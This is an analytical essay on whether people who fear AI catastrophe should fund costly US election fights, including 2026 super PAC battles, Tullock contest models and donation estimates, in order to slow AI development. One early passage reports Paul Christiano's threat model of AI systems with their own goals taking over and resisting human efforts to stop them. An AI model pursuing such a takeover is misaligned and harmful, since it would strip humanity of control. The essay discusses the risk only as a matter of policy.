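# Whether political fights that slow AI are worth their cost to people who expect AI catastrophe

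## What the dispute is about

Some people who think advanced AI is likely to kill or disempower humanity want to slow its development by drawing AI companies and their investors into expensive political fights, including fights the safety side will probably lose. Their reasoning, the diversion argument, is that money and attention spent on politics do not go into building AI. Others who share the fear answer that such fights use up money that safety work needs. A third group supports the fights because it expects to win some of them, scare opponents off and make voters care about AI. The three groups can all draw on the American midterm elections of November 2026, in which two rival networks of AI donors paid for campaigns on opposite sides.

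### Why people with a high p(doom) want delay

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent loss of human control, though some people also count the collapse of civilisation. The estimates in Axios's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cover nearly the whole range. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, says 99.99%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gives 10% to 20% but adds that anyone who offers such a number "is really just making a wild guess". Nobody has a method for deriving the figure, so it mostly reflects how worried a person is.

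It also leaves out when the danger arrives, which matters to anyone who hopes to delay it. Paul Christiano, who invented a standard way of training AI from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he means by a takeover that AI systems with goals of their own run things on Earth, and that a person who tried to stop them would do about as well as someone who tried to stop the US military. He put the risk for next year at about 10% (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one in three chance that, on the current path, a superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. The two figures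 are compatible because a system can have that power and not use it.

Even for someone with a high p(doom), the value of delay depends largely on whether the extra time is used to reduce the risk. If companies wait a year and then build the same system in the same way, the risk is unchanged. Someone whose p(doom) is 50%, and who thinks a year of extra work would lower it to 47%, expects the delay to raise the chance of survival by three percentage points. Someone else at 50% who expects no useful work during the year would gain only the year itself, which has some value but is a much weaker reason to spend money on delay.

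So the case for delay depends on what people would do with the time. Christiano would first use it to improve security. He wants the labs to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. He argues, as does Häggström (2026) in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, that a foreign adversary could steal a dangerous system halfway through its development. If the company then saw its own models going wrong, it could no longer safely slow down, because a rival would have the same technology.

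Researchers could also use the extra time to look for better approaches to alignment, the work of making a powerful system do what people ask in the way they mean it. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting humans control a superintelligence. Anthropic (2026) argues that governments "need time" to build the capacity to contain risks, and that they should eventually have a way to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

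### What counts as a contest, and how the money moves

A political contest here means an election, bill, ballot measure or regulatory dispute in which both sides spend to win. The diversion argument depends on the opponent's spending, so open letters and unopposed bills do not count.

AI politics in 2025 and 2026 took several of these forms. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a larger bill, but the Senate removed it. In New York, legislators passed the RAISE Act, a safety law for AI developers, and Governor Kathy Hochul got them to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties before she signed it. Alex Bores, who co-wrote the act, ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026 and lost a primary in which both AI networks spent heavily. On election day that November, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to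 *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

American law limits how much a person can give a candidate for Congress, but not how much they can give a super PAC. For 2025 and 2026, an individual could give a candidate at most $3,500 per election, with the primary and the general election counted separately, according to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court permitted unlimited corporate and union spending on elections in *Citizens United v. FEC*. A related case and later FEC decisions then allowed committees to raise and spend without limit, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. A super PAC may buy as many advertisements as it likes, but it may not give money to a candidate or coordinate its spending with one.

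Almost anyone can give money to a super PAC. The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists the main exceptions, which are foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations. The investor Marc Andreessen, who could give a House candidate at most $3,500 for a primary, gave one AI super PAC $25 million, about seven thousand times as much.

Super PACs must name their donors, but nonprofits organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code need not, so critics call them "dark money" groups. Politics cannot be such a group's primary activity, which lawyers have usually taken to mean that the group must spend less than half its money on it. What counts as politics is not sharply defined, though. A nonprofit can run an "issue ad" that praises or attacks a named candidate's record on AI, and NOTUS explains that the ad escapes the stricter reporting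 rules if it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat".

A nonprofit can also give money to a super PAC, whose public filings then list the nonprofit but not its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that at least $5.5 million reached super PACs this way through one AI safety group. This makes the diversion argument hard to test, because we can't tell whether political money would otherwise have gone into AI development without knowing who gave it, and public records don't show who gave some of it.

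### The two networks

Leading the Future, the larger of the two, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million promised. Its leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, wanted to repeat the success of Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to reward friendly candidates and help defeat hostile ones. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz*, quotes Vlasto and Moffatt describing their opponents as "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment". Supporters and opponents of a slowdown therefore agree that they are fighting over whether to slow AI.

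The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws (preemption). It has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. It also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, and in the last weeks of the 2026 campaign it added a committee for candidates who support data centres.

Most of Leading the Future's disclosed money comes from four people. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a tracker of political spending, lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. The Brockmans give as private individuals, and OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms. The committees' filings show $80.8 million, according to the tracker. Axios' *AI influence network takes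 shape as cash piles up* reports that the network and its affiliates had announced $140 million by April. Money held by the network's nonprofit may account for some of the gap.

Public First began in November 2025 in response to Leading the Future. It is run by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Its parent, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit tied to three super PACs, one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, a quarter of it in the preceding ten days, Axios reported in *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The organisers attribute that surge to anger at Leading the Future's spending.

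When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift to the group in February, it listed the policies they share. Both want AI companies to disclose how they manage risks. They want Congress to write a strong federal framework, but not to override state laws unless it enacts stronger safeguards. They also want the government to control exports of AI chips and regulate the nearest dangers, which are biological weapons and cyberattacks made with AI's help. The list includes no pause or limit on what AI systems can do. If Public First won a race, someone with a high p(doom) who wants years of delay would get a legislator who favours disclosure and safeguards.

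The two programmes are also closer than the advertising suggests. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that both networks accept some guardrails. Leading the Future supports the final, weaker RAISE Act, though it opposed Bores for backing a tougher version. Carson calls preemption "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Congress passes a comprehensive law. The two networks disagree most sharply about what happens to state laws before then.

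Anthropic, the best-known funder of Public First Action, gave it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Newspapers at first assumed that the February money would pay for campaign advertisements. In April, after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the rules on government contractors, Anthropic disclosed that it had barred the use of the money to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. In July, Anthropic described the condition more broadly, saying that neither gift may pay for efforts to elect or defeat candidates at any level of government.

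The condition probably matters less than it first seems. Anthropic's millions can pay for public education and policy work, which leaves other donors' money free for campaigns. They also increase the nonprofit's non-political spending, which raises the amount the tax rules let it spend on politics. People at Anthropic also give directly to the super PACs. Amodei gave $1 million in May 2026, and Citation Needed's *Public First* lists several of the company's researchers as donors, including one who gave $999,900. Other donors have no evident stake in an AI company. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000, told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the industry's political spending.

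### The parts of a contest's value

Whether a contest is worth its cost comes down to a short sum:

value = (p × W) + L − A − B

Here *p* is the chance that the safety side wins, and *W* is what a win is worth. Strictly, *p* should be the amount by which the safety side's money raises that chance, because a friendly candidate might win anyway. *L* is whatever the fight achieves even if the safety side loses. It covers the resources the fight draws away from AI development, the opponents or politicians it deters, and the public attention it attracts. *A* is what the same money would have achieved in its best alternative use, and *B* is the backlash.

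In an invented example, a donor is considering a $10 million campaign. If every term is measured in millions of dollars' worth of good safety research, *A* is 10. If the campaign raises the chance of victory by 20 percentage points and a victory is worth 30, the first term is 6. With a backlash of 1, the fight is worthwhile only if *L* is more than 5. In a hopeless race the first term is zero, so *L* has to be more than 11.

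The diversion argument rests on one component of *L*, the resources drawn away from building AI. Its supporters can set *p* at zero and still consider the contest worthwhile if the other side spends enough resources on it that would otherwise have gone to AI.

People who back contests for ordinary political reasons rely on *p* × *W* and on the rest of *L*. Daniel Eth, in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, argued when Public First was new that its money would go further than its rival's because most voters already want AI regulation. He also expected that two big super PACs on opposite sides would make AI matter more to voters when they choose whom to vote for. His case does not depend on the labs having less money to build with.

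Those who call the fights a waste emphasize *A* and *B*. They can grant that a win would be valuable and that even a lost fight does some good, and still think that the money would do more elsewhere or that the fight will make enemies who seriously harm the safety side.

Some of these terms can change sign. Deterrence is the obvious example, because Leading the Future copied its whole method from a group that beat a few politicians to worry the others. If a safety-minded candidate loses badly and in public, other legislators may decide to leave AI alone, and *L* shrinks or becomes negative. The first two camps also interpret the more than $8 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores in opposite ways. Believers in diversion see it as money that didn't buy chips, while people who wanted Bores in Congress see it as money that helped keep him out.

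## The argument that a lost fight still slows AI development

The plainest written statement of the diversion argument is a reader's comment on a blog post. The post, Scott Alexander's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* (2025), asks why so little money goes into American politics. One reader objected that AI safety donors would be in a tug-of-war with people who have far more money. Another replied that even a losing side forces its opponents to divert resources from improving AI, and that anyone who believes in AI doom should count this as a gain in itself. Supporters don't seem to have set the argument out at greater length, so any step-by-step version is a reconstruction. A strong one goes like this:

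1. AI developers and their investors have limited money, staff and attention.
2. When a bill or a candidate threatens their business, they spend some of these on politics.
3. Part of what they spend would otherwise have gone into building AI, so development slows.
4. Slower development lowers the risk of catastrophe, or at least puts it off.
5. So a fight that the safety side loses still buys some safety, and it is worth paying for if the same money would buy less elsewhere.

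How much a lost fight slows AI depends on two numbers. The exchange ratio is how many dollars the opponent spends on the fight for each dollar the safety side spends. The displaced share is the fraction of the opponent's political spending that would otherwise have gone into building AI. Their product is the amount each safety dollar takes out of AI development. If industry spends $2 for every safety dollar, and a tenth of that would have gone into building AI, the amount is 20 cents. To justify the spending on these grounds, a donor has to believe that taking 20 cents from AI development does more good than giving a dollar to safety research.

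The first step is more convincing for attention than for money. A large AI company can usually replace $10 million by borrowing or selling shares, but it can't give its chief executive more hours in the week. Super PAC fights mostly use up money, though, and political professionals run the super PACs. Zac Moffatt, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, heads a conservative consulting firm, so the super PAC is probably not taking his time away from AI development.

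Some evidence supports the second step. When Leading the Future launched, Fortune (2025) reported that it would help counter the case for regulation made by Geoffrey Hinton and another leading AI researcher, Yoshua Bengio. Its supporters included the AI company Perplexity and the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway. The network's donors had promised their first $100 million before Public First existed, so bills and public warnings may have been enough to alarm them. But the donors also wanted a national rulebook and had just watched the cryptocurrency industry succeed with the same method, so they might have spent much of the money anyway.

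Some of the people who gave to Public First Action out of anger at industry spending might otherwise have funded safety research. An industry strategist could therefore argue that the political fight diverts money from the safety side too.

Some writers hold the view behind the fourth step without mentioning elections. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (2025) criticised the American government for giving away its advantages over China in AI. In the comments, Thane Ruthenis replied that safety advocates should not interfere. Ruthenis called policies that slow only the United States, or slow everyone, "great", and welcomed anything that cost American labs chips, energy or talent. Ruthenis took seriously the objection that a ban on the most dangerous research would be easier to enforce if the West controlled the chips, but would still give up that advantage in exchange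 for a few more years. In the same thread, Richard Ngo asked why anyone would urge opponents to stop "shooting themselves in the foot".

Donors pay nothing when an opponent blunders, but they would have to pay for the slowdown that the diversion argument describes. Someone could agree with Ruthenis about every policy on the list and still think political fights are too expensive a way to get the same result.

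### Raising rivals' costs

Economists have long studied a similar tactic among companies, in which one firm raises a rival's costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive out a smaller one. Predatory pricing is expensive because the large firm sells more and so loses money faster than its victim, in the hope of profits that may never come. Raising a rival's costs can pay immediately, even if the rival stays in business. The rival produces less, so the attacker can charge more or take some of its customers. The attacker doesn't need to be richer than its victim, and some methods, such as a compulsory product standard that the attacker already meets, cost it almost nothing.

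Advertising is the closest parallel to an election fight. When a company that advertises efficiently increases its spending, less efficient rivals have to spend even more to match the effect. The campaign can therefore be profitable even if it attracts no new customers. Salop and Scheffman also mention companies that use politics to impose expensive regulations on their rivals, and sometimes on themselves.

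Unlike these companies, a safety donor who wants to slow AI only needs AI developers to produce less. The donor doesn't need to profit from it, so it doesn't matter that safety charities don't sell a competing product.

But whether the rival produces less depends on the kind of cost. In the model, rivals cut back because each additional unit has become more expensive to make. Higher wages or material prices have that effect, but a fixed cost, such as a single large bill, does not. Political spending is mostly a fixed cost. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory has concentrated on variable costs, which rise with output.

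Suppose an AI company expects a $1 billion training run to earn $1.5 billion. If it spends $10 million on an election, it would still go ahead with the run, because that money is gone either way and the run's expected profit is still $500 million. It would cut back only if it couldn't raise another $10 million. The diversion argument therefore applies only when developers or investors are short of cash, and it is weakest for those who can borrow easily.

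If the safety side wins a law requiring expensive security tests for every new model, each model costs more to produce. According to the theory, this kind of cost should reduce output. The economic case that a political fight slows AI is therefore clearer when the safety side wins than when it loses.

### What each side would spend

The exchange ratio is easier to analyse than the displaced share, because economists have a standard model, from Gordon Tullock, of contests in which both sides pay whether they win or lose. Corchón's *The theory of contests* introduces it with two political parties that advertise to win an election. Each side's chance of winning is its share of total spending, so a side that spends $6 million against $4 million has a 60% chance of winning.

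Suppose a win is worth *W* dollars to the safety side and *V* dollars to industry, and that they spend *x* and *y*. The safety side wants to maximise its chance of winning times the value of the prize, minus what it spends:

*W* × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

An extra dollar raises its chance by *y*/(*x* + *y*)². It should keep spending until the next dollar brings back exactly one dollar, which happens when *Wy*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. By the same reasoning, industry stops when *Vx*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. Since both expressions equal 1, *Wy* = *Vx*, and therefore:

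*y*/*x* = *V*/*W*

The left side is the exchange ratio. In equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing only its own budget, the ratio equals the prize's value to industry divided by its value to the safety side.

From the same two equations, the safety side spends *W*²*V*/(*W* + *V*)² and industry spends *WV*²/(*W* + *V*)², which agrees with the more general formula in Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden's *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026). If the prize is worth $40 million to the safety side and $20 million to industry, they spend about $8.9 million and $4.4 million. The safety side wins two times in three, but makes industry spend only 50 cents for each dollar it spends itself. If the two values are swapped, the safety side spends about $4.4 million, makes industry spend about $8.9 million, and wins one time in three.

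A side makes its opponent spend more than it spends itself only when the opponent cares more about the prize, and in that case the first side will probably lose. At an exchange ratio of 4, with industry spending four dollars for each dollar from the safety side, the safety side's chance of winning is one in five. A donor therefore has to choose between fights the safety side is likely to win and fights that divert more industry money than they use. In the race over Alex Bores's seat, the safety side spent more than $18 million against industry's $8 million, according to Encode, as one would expect if it cared more about the result.

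In this model, it also never pays industry to spend more than a quarter of what winning is worth to it, whatever the safety side does. If a race is worth $20 million to industry, industry spends at most $5 million, and it spends that much when the two sides value the race equally. If the safety side instead values the race at $80 million, industry's spending falls to $3.2 million, because industry sees less point in trying. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) describes the same pattern, in which a side that is likely to lose tends to give up when its opponent becomes keener.

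More persuasive advertising doesn't improve the exchange ratio, at least in the simplest version. Suppose Eth is right that Public First's money goes further, so that each safety dollar has twice the effect of an industry dollar, and both sides value winning a race at $20 million. Both then spend $4.4 million, and the safety side wins two times in three. Its advantage improves its odds but leaves the ratio unchanged, because a lopsided contest gives both sides the same reason to spend less. When Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues assume that one side's money loses its effect more slowly as spending grows, that side spends relatively more. If the safety side had this advantage, its exchange ratio would be worse.

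Fighting in more places does not necessarily help. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests* (2026) analyses two unequal players who fight several battles at once for one prize. If spending has a weak enough effect on each battle, each player splits their spending equally among the battles, so the ratio of one player's spending to the other's is the same in every battle.

The best disputes for diverting the industry's resources are therefore those that matter a great deal to industry and little to the safety side. A tax break for data centres might be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a developer while barely affecting the risk of catastrophe. Someone who wanted only to use up the industry's resources would pick that fight over one about a safety law.

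Industry may also care about a race for reasons beyond the seat. According to *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, a forum post written during the race, Leading the Future wanted to make an example of Bores and scare other officials away from AI safety. A race worth $5 million to industry for the seat alone could be worth $20 million as a warning. But this weakens the diversion argument, because the safety side then has more reason to prevent the warning, so *W* rises too.

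Counting everything the AI industry has at stake would also overestimate *V*. Suppose a friendly law is worth $20 million to one investor and $5 million to each of ten others, and all of them benefit no matter who pays. In this model the first investor funds the whole campaign, because another dollar of spending would return less than a dollar to any of the others. The industry has $70 million at stake but spends as if it had $20 million. This may partly explain why four people supplied most of Leading the Future's disclosed money. Safety donors are also tempted to let someone else pay, although those who want to save everyone's lives presumably count the benefit to other people as well as their own.

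### What the model leaves out

In the standard model, both sides set their budgets at the same time. The diversion argument is stronger if the safety side can move first, commit publicly to a small sum and stick to it. The table shows industry's best reply when it values the prize at $20 million.

| Safety side commits | Industry's best reply | Exchange ratio | Safety side's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
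| $1 million | $3.5 million | 3.5 | 22% |
| $2 million | $4.3 million | 2.2 | 32% |
| $5 million | $5 million | 1 | 50% |
| $10 million | $4.1 million | 0.4 | 71% |
| $20 million | nothing | 0 | 100% |

The first row shows roughly the best case in theory for a deliberately lost fight. The safety side spends a small amount and industry spends several times more in response, even if the safety side cares more about winning. But this requires industry to believe that the safety side will stop at $1 million, which it may doubt because donors can keep adding money until the last weeks of a campaign. The ceiling still applies, so a donor who wants to drain large sums this way needs many separate fights.

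Both sides in the model also know how much the other cares, so neither can bluff. Real campaigns announce their budgets long before they spend them. Eth reported that Public First planned to spend between $50 million and $100 million in 2026, and an opponent had to decide how much of that to believe. A bluff can raise or lower the opponent's spending, because an opponent who expects an even fight raises more money, while one who expects a hopeless fight may save it. Someone who wants to divert industry's money into the fight should therefore try to look about as committed as industry is, since exaggerating further would make industry spend less.

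Threats can also work without any spending. If Leading the Future frightens legislators by attacking one candidate, it may win later disputes without buying an advertisement, so industry gets the policy it wanted and diverts no money from AI development. The safety side can also make threats without campaign spending, because a legislator can alarm AI investors by introducing a bill. An exchange ratio calculated from advertising bills would leave out both effects.

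The sides also differ in total wealth, but the model puts no limit on what either can afford. In July 2026, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* described safety groups as far behind industry in fundraising. Leading the Future had about $31 million left after spending more than $24 million on primaries by the end of June, according to the CNBC article that Rep. Lieu's office republished. Public First's Republican super PAC had less than $315,000. Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC with support from tech workers, had less than $400,000.

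When one side has much less money, an exchange ratio of 1 can be a bad trade for it. Suppose safety donors have $500 million to give and AI investors have $50 billion. If each side spends $10 million, the safety side has used 2% of its money and industry has used 0.02%. For both sides to use the same share, industry would have to spend $100 for every $1 the safety side spends, which is an exchange ratio of 100.

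Great wealth probably raises the exchange ratio somewhat. A billionaire gives up very little by spending another million, so the same victory is worth more dollars to a billionaire than to a poorer donor, and *V* goes up. But money that an investor hardly misses is less likely to have come out of an AI project. Spending may therefore do the least to slow the richest opponents, even though they may be the easiest to draw into it.

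People also don't always compete as the model predicts. In *Inequality and Competitive Effort*, Fallucchi, Ramalingam and colleagues had people play two-person Tullock contests in a laboratory with unequal resources, abilities or possible outcomes. People competed hardest when their abilities were unequal, and the disadvantaged players reacted very aggressively where theory predicts they would ease off. Unequal resources did not produce the same reaction. If AI investors think public opinion puts them at a disadvantage, they may spend more than the model predicts, which would strengthen the diversion argument. But this is only weak evidence of how investors would behave, because laboratory stakes are far smaller than a super PAC's.

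Spending on American politics as a whole suggests the opposite. Alexander observed that Americans spent $5 billion on the 2018 elections and $12 billion on almonds, although the oil industry alone made about $500 billion a year and had strong political opinions. The model predicts much more political spending. If a friendly Congress were worth $10 billion to an AI investor and the same to the other side, each would spend $2.5 billion, about 18 times what Leading the Future and its affiliates had announced by April 2026. The donors may think that politics is worth much less to them, or that money has little effect on elections. In either case, a safety campaign would provoke less industry spending than the industry's size suggests.

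## The argument that fights pay through winning, deterrence and public attention

Most people who fund these fights want to win some elections, make legislators less afraid of the AI industry's money, and turn AI into an issue that decides votes. They don't expect to exhaust the industry's resources. Their case largely responds to what the cryptocurrency industry did in 2024.

### The defeat of Katie Porter

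Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Leading the Future copied, registered with the FEC in 2023. FactCheck.org's profile, *Fairshake*, lists the crypto exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz among the PAC's largest donors. Scott Alexander says on his blog Astral Codex Ten that Fairshake raised $260 million for the 2024 elections. He considers AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, the most effective single-issue group before Fairshake, and it raised $87 million that year. The real estate group that usually comes second raised $20 million.

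Fairshake's best-known target was Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman from California who ran for the Senate in 2024. Porter had criticised cryptocurrency and was an ally of Senator Elizabeth Warren, another critic. Three weeks before the primary, she learned that Fairshake was about to spend roughly $10 million against her. According to The New Yorker's *Silicon Valley's Influence Game* (2024), she had taken years to raise $30 million for her whole campaign and had never heard of the group. Its advertisements accused her of mistreating her staff and did not mention cryptocurrency, which few voters cared about. She came third.

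According to Alexander, political committees usually give to incumbents who are sure to win and to both sides in close races. This buys goodwill, and a legislator may take a donor's call first. Fairshake did the same, but it also followed AIPAC in picking a few opponents and spending heavily to defeat them. If a $10 million campaign against one candidate makes 200 legislators more cautious, it costs $50,000 per legislator.

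It is hard to tell how much of the industry's later success came from fear. Alexander concedes that nobody can prove Porter would have won without the advertisements. Candidates Fairshake supported won 85% of their primaries, but many of them were safe incumbents who would have won anyway. The House passed a crypto-friendly bill two months after Porter's defeat, and both presidential candidates courted the industry. Some of the industry's influence came from winning seats. According to Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*, several members Fairshake helped elect joined the committees that drafted a 2025 law on stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a fixed value.

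The best statistical evidence concerns that same law, the GENIUS Act, which 102 House Democrats supported. In *Move Fast and Break Everything*, Ferguson, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that Democrats who had received more crypto money were more likely to vote for it, after controlling for ideology and for the income and ethnic make-up of their districts. Each extra $1,000 was associated with 0.2% higher odds of a yes vote, and an extra $100,000 with about 22% higher odds. But donors may have given to people who already agreed with them. The study also measured money that helped a legislator, so it would miss one who received nothing and voted yes out of fear. Members' margins of victory did not predict their votes, which counts slightly against the fear explanation, although a member with a safe seat may still worry about a primary.

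Crypto also had no organised opponent. Adam Green, who runs a progressive campaign group, told Borgula (2026) that the industry had frightened politicians away from regulation by being "the only player on the block". Supporters of AI safety super PACs hope to give the AI industry an organised opponent. A legislator who expects $5 million of help after a $5 million attack has much less reason to avoid AI bills. If the promise of help discourages the attack, the safety side keeps its $5 million. For the promise to be believable, the safety side has to hold money in reserve and probably spend some of it at least once.

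Alexander thought that ordinary donors could help show politicians that the safety side could defend its friends. If a thousand people each gave a candidate the $7,000 maximum, half for the primary and half for the general election, the candidate would receive $7 million. Candidates prefer this "hard money" to super PAC advertising because they control how it is spent. Alexander argued that a large number of donations to Alex Bores on the first day of his campaign might show other politicians that they could count on similar support.

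Eric Neyman, who has written several analyses of political giving for AI safety donors, explained the threat in his April 2026 *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, arguing that Leading the Future wasn't really trying to lower Bores's chances. Bores was already an underdog, and if he lost, the network could take the credit whether or not its advertisements had mattered. Neyman's contacts in Washington told him that advisers were warning members of Congress against taking pro-safety positions. Neyman expected the network to look "like a paper tiger" if Bores won.

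Neyman expects legislators to draw opposite conclusions from a one-point win and a one-point loss, though he admits they would be wrong to, since the network would be equally strong in both cases. A close race with a famous target is therefore worth far more than one seat to whichever side wins it, and Bores went on to lose. One reader suggested that well-known commentators could weaken the threat more cheaply by explaining that the attacks had helped Bores, because the threat depends on politicians overestimating what the advertisements do. Someone replied that attack advertisements are unpleasant for their target however little they affect the result.

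### Why a smaller network might keep up

Daniel Eth at first expected the AI industry to come close to matching crypto's political dominance. He changed his mind in late 2025, when Public First appeared. He gave six reasons why Public First might compete successfully against a richer rival.

First, political spending has diminishing returns. A network starts with the races it cares about most, and with primaries, where money has more effect than in general elections. Within a primary, early advertisements introduce the candidate, while later ones have to persuade voters who already know who the candidate is. A network with $100 million therefore spends its second $50 million on worse opportunities than its first.

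Suppose the effect of spending grows with its square root, so that four times the money has twice the effect. A network with $50 million then has 71% of the effect of one with $100 million. If each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effect, the smaller network wins 41% of the time, compared with 33% if returns did not fall. Falling returns narrow the gap, but Eth has to rely on his other reasons to close it.

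Bores's race can't show whether a smaller network can compete, because the safety side spent more than twice as much there as Leading the Future did (Fortune, 2026).

Public opinion probably matters more to Eth's case. He says that practically every poll shows voters of both parties are sceptical of AI and favour more regulation. A politician whose donors disagree with voters has a difficult choice, but if there are large donors on both sides, the politician can side with the voters and still have money for the campaign. For this to work, the safety network doesn't have to outspend the industry, only to spend enough that the industry's money is no longer decisive. Eth also thinks most politicians privately share the public's view of AI and are tired of technology companies that resist every rule.

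Industry money may even hurt the candidates it is meant to help. Bores campaigned on Leading the Future's opposition to him, and Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argued that the crypto industry's super PAC strategy doesn't work for AI. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PAC money in his state Senate campaign and won.

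The November results fit this view but don't prove it. The day after the election, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve decided competitive races in which crypto or AI super PACs had spent money, and the side they backed had lost nine. However, Democrats won control of Congress in the same election, so some of the losing candidates were probably Republicans who would have lost even without AI donors' backing. White's count also combines the two industries.

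Public support alone isn't enough because, as Eth argues, salience also matters, meaning how much weight voters give an issue when choosing a candidate. Voters can favour regulation by a wide margin and still vote on inflation or healthcare. Donors have the most influence over questions that voters ignore, which is why Fairshake's advertisements were about things other than crypto. The group had almost no interest in "explaining how crypto works", according to a person quoted in Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024). A public fight between two large AI networks attracts journalists, and they tell voters who is paying for the advertisements and why.

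Neyman had expected Bores to say little about AI, because few voters cared about it. After Leading the Future named Bores as its first target, he made AI arguably his main issue and received national coverage that is rare for a House candidate. In April, Neyman raised his estimate of Bores's chances from 20% to 30%, and he thought the attacks had helped.

Brad Carson of Public First called the loss a "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", and said he would welcome another such fight because this one had made AI safety a salient issue, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed". Kovacevich has a point, because campaigners who count both victory and defeat as success can't learn much from either. But Carson's claim can be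 tested, since if he is right, more voters should mention AI as a reason for their vote after such a fight than before it.

Public attention to AI also doesn't guarantee attention to the catastrophe that people with a high p(doom) fear. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes anger about data centres as one force behind the Democratic victories. A voter angry about a data centre may want lower electricity bills and have no view on whether AI could escape human control. Legislators who respond to that anger could pass laws that don't change the risk of catastrophe.

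Another of Eth's reasons is that Public First can concentrate its money on a narrower programme, while Leading the Future also argues about data centres and energy. The last is that a rich network on the safety side surprised politicians, who had always known that AI companies could spend heavily on elections. If Public First spent $50 million and its rival $100 million, Eth expected politicians to notice mainly how much the safety side had raised. This advantage should fade, because such spending will not be a surprise the second time.

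He did not conclude that the safety side should spend less. Its potential donors include early investors in Anthropic and OpenAI, and he thought they could match the industry dollar for dollar. If the safety side's money does go further, equal spending would give it more influence than the industry.

### Neyman's price for a chance at a seat

Few supporters of these fights have quantified their case. Neyman did so on October 20, 2025, the day Bores announced his candidacy. He estimated that $85,000 given that day would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point, and he put about a 50% chance on the true figure being between $40,000 and $170,000.

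A donation changes the result only if the candidate would otherwise have lost by a few votes, so Neyman began with the chance of a narrow loss. He expected about 90,000 people to vote in the Democratic primary, which would decide the seat because the district is safely Democratic. As a rough check, he treated every winning margin from 0 to 30 points as equally likely, which gives a 1 in 30 chance of a margin below one point. He gave Bores a two in three chance of finishing in the top two, and then an even chance of being the narrow loser. Multiplying these gives 1 in 90, or 1.1%. A more detailed simulation gave 1.45%, or 1.6% for a loss by fewer than 1,000 votes.

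He then guessed that each extra vote would cost $300, triple the $100 figure that people in politics use casually, because Manhattan is expensive and the candidates there would be well funded. At that price, 1,000 votes cost $300,000 and have a 1.6% chance of changing the result, so each percentage point of that chance costs about $190,000.

Two adjustments reduced this to $85,000. First, Neyman counted money given on the first day as worth 2.5 times as much as money given in 2026, because early donations help a candidate win endorsements and discourage rivals. Second, he deducted about 10% of the benefit for the industry spending that a successful fundraiser might provoke. He assumed an 80% chance that the industry's super PAC would enter the race even if Bores raised little, in which case he expected it to spend about $300,000 more if Bores raised an extra $1 million on the first day. He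 also gave a 5% chance that the extra money would draw the super PAC into a race it would otherwise have ignored, where it would spend about $2 million. He valued a super PAC dollar at a quarter of an early donated dollar, so the two effects cancelled about 8.5% of the benefit, which he rounded up.

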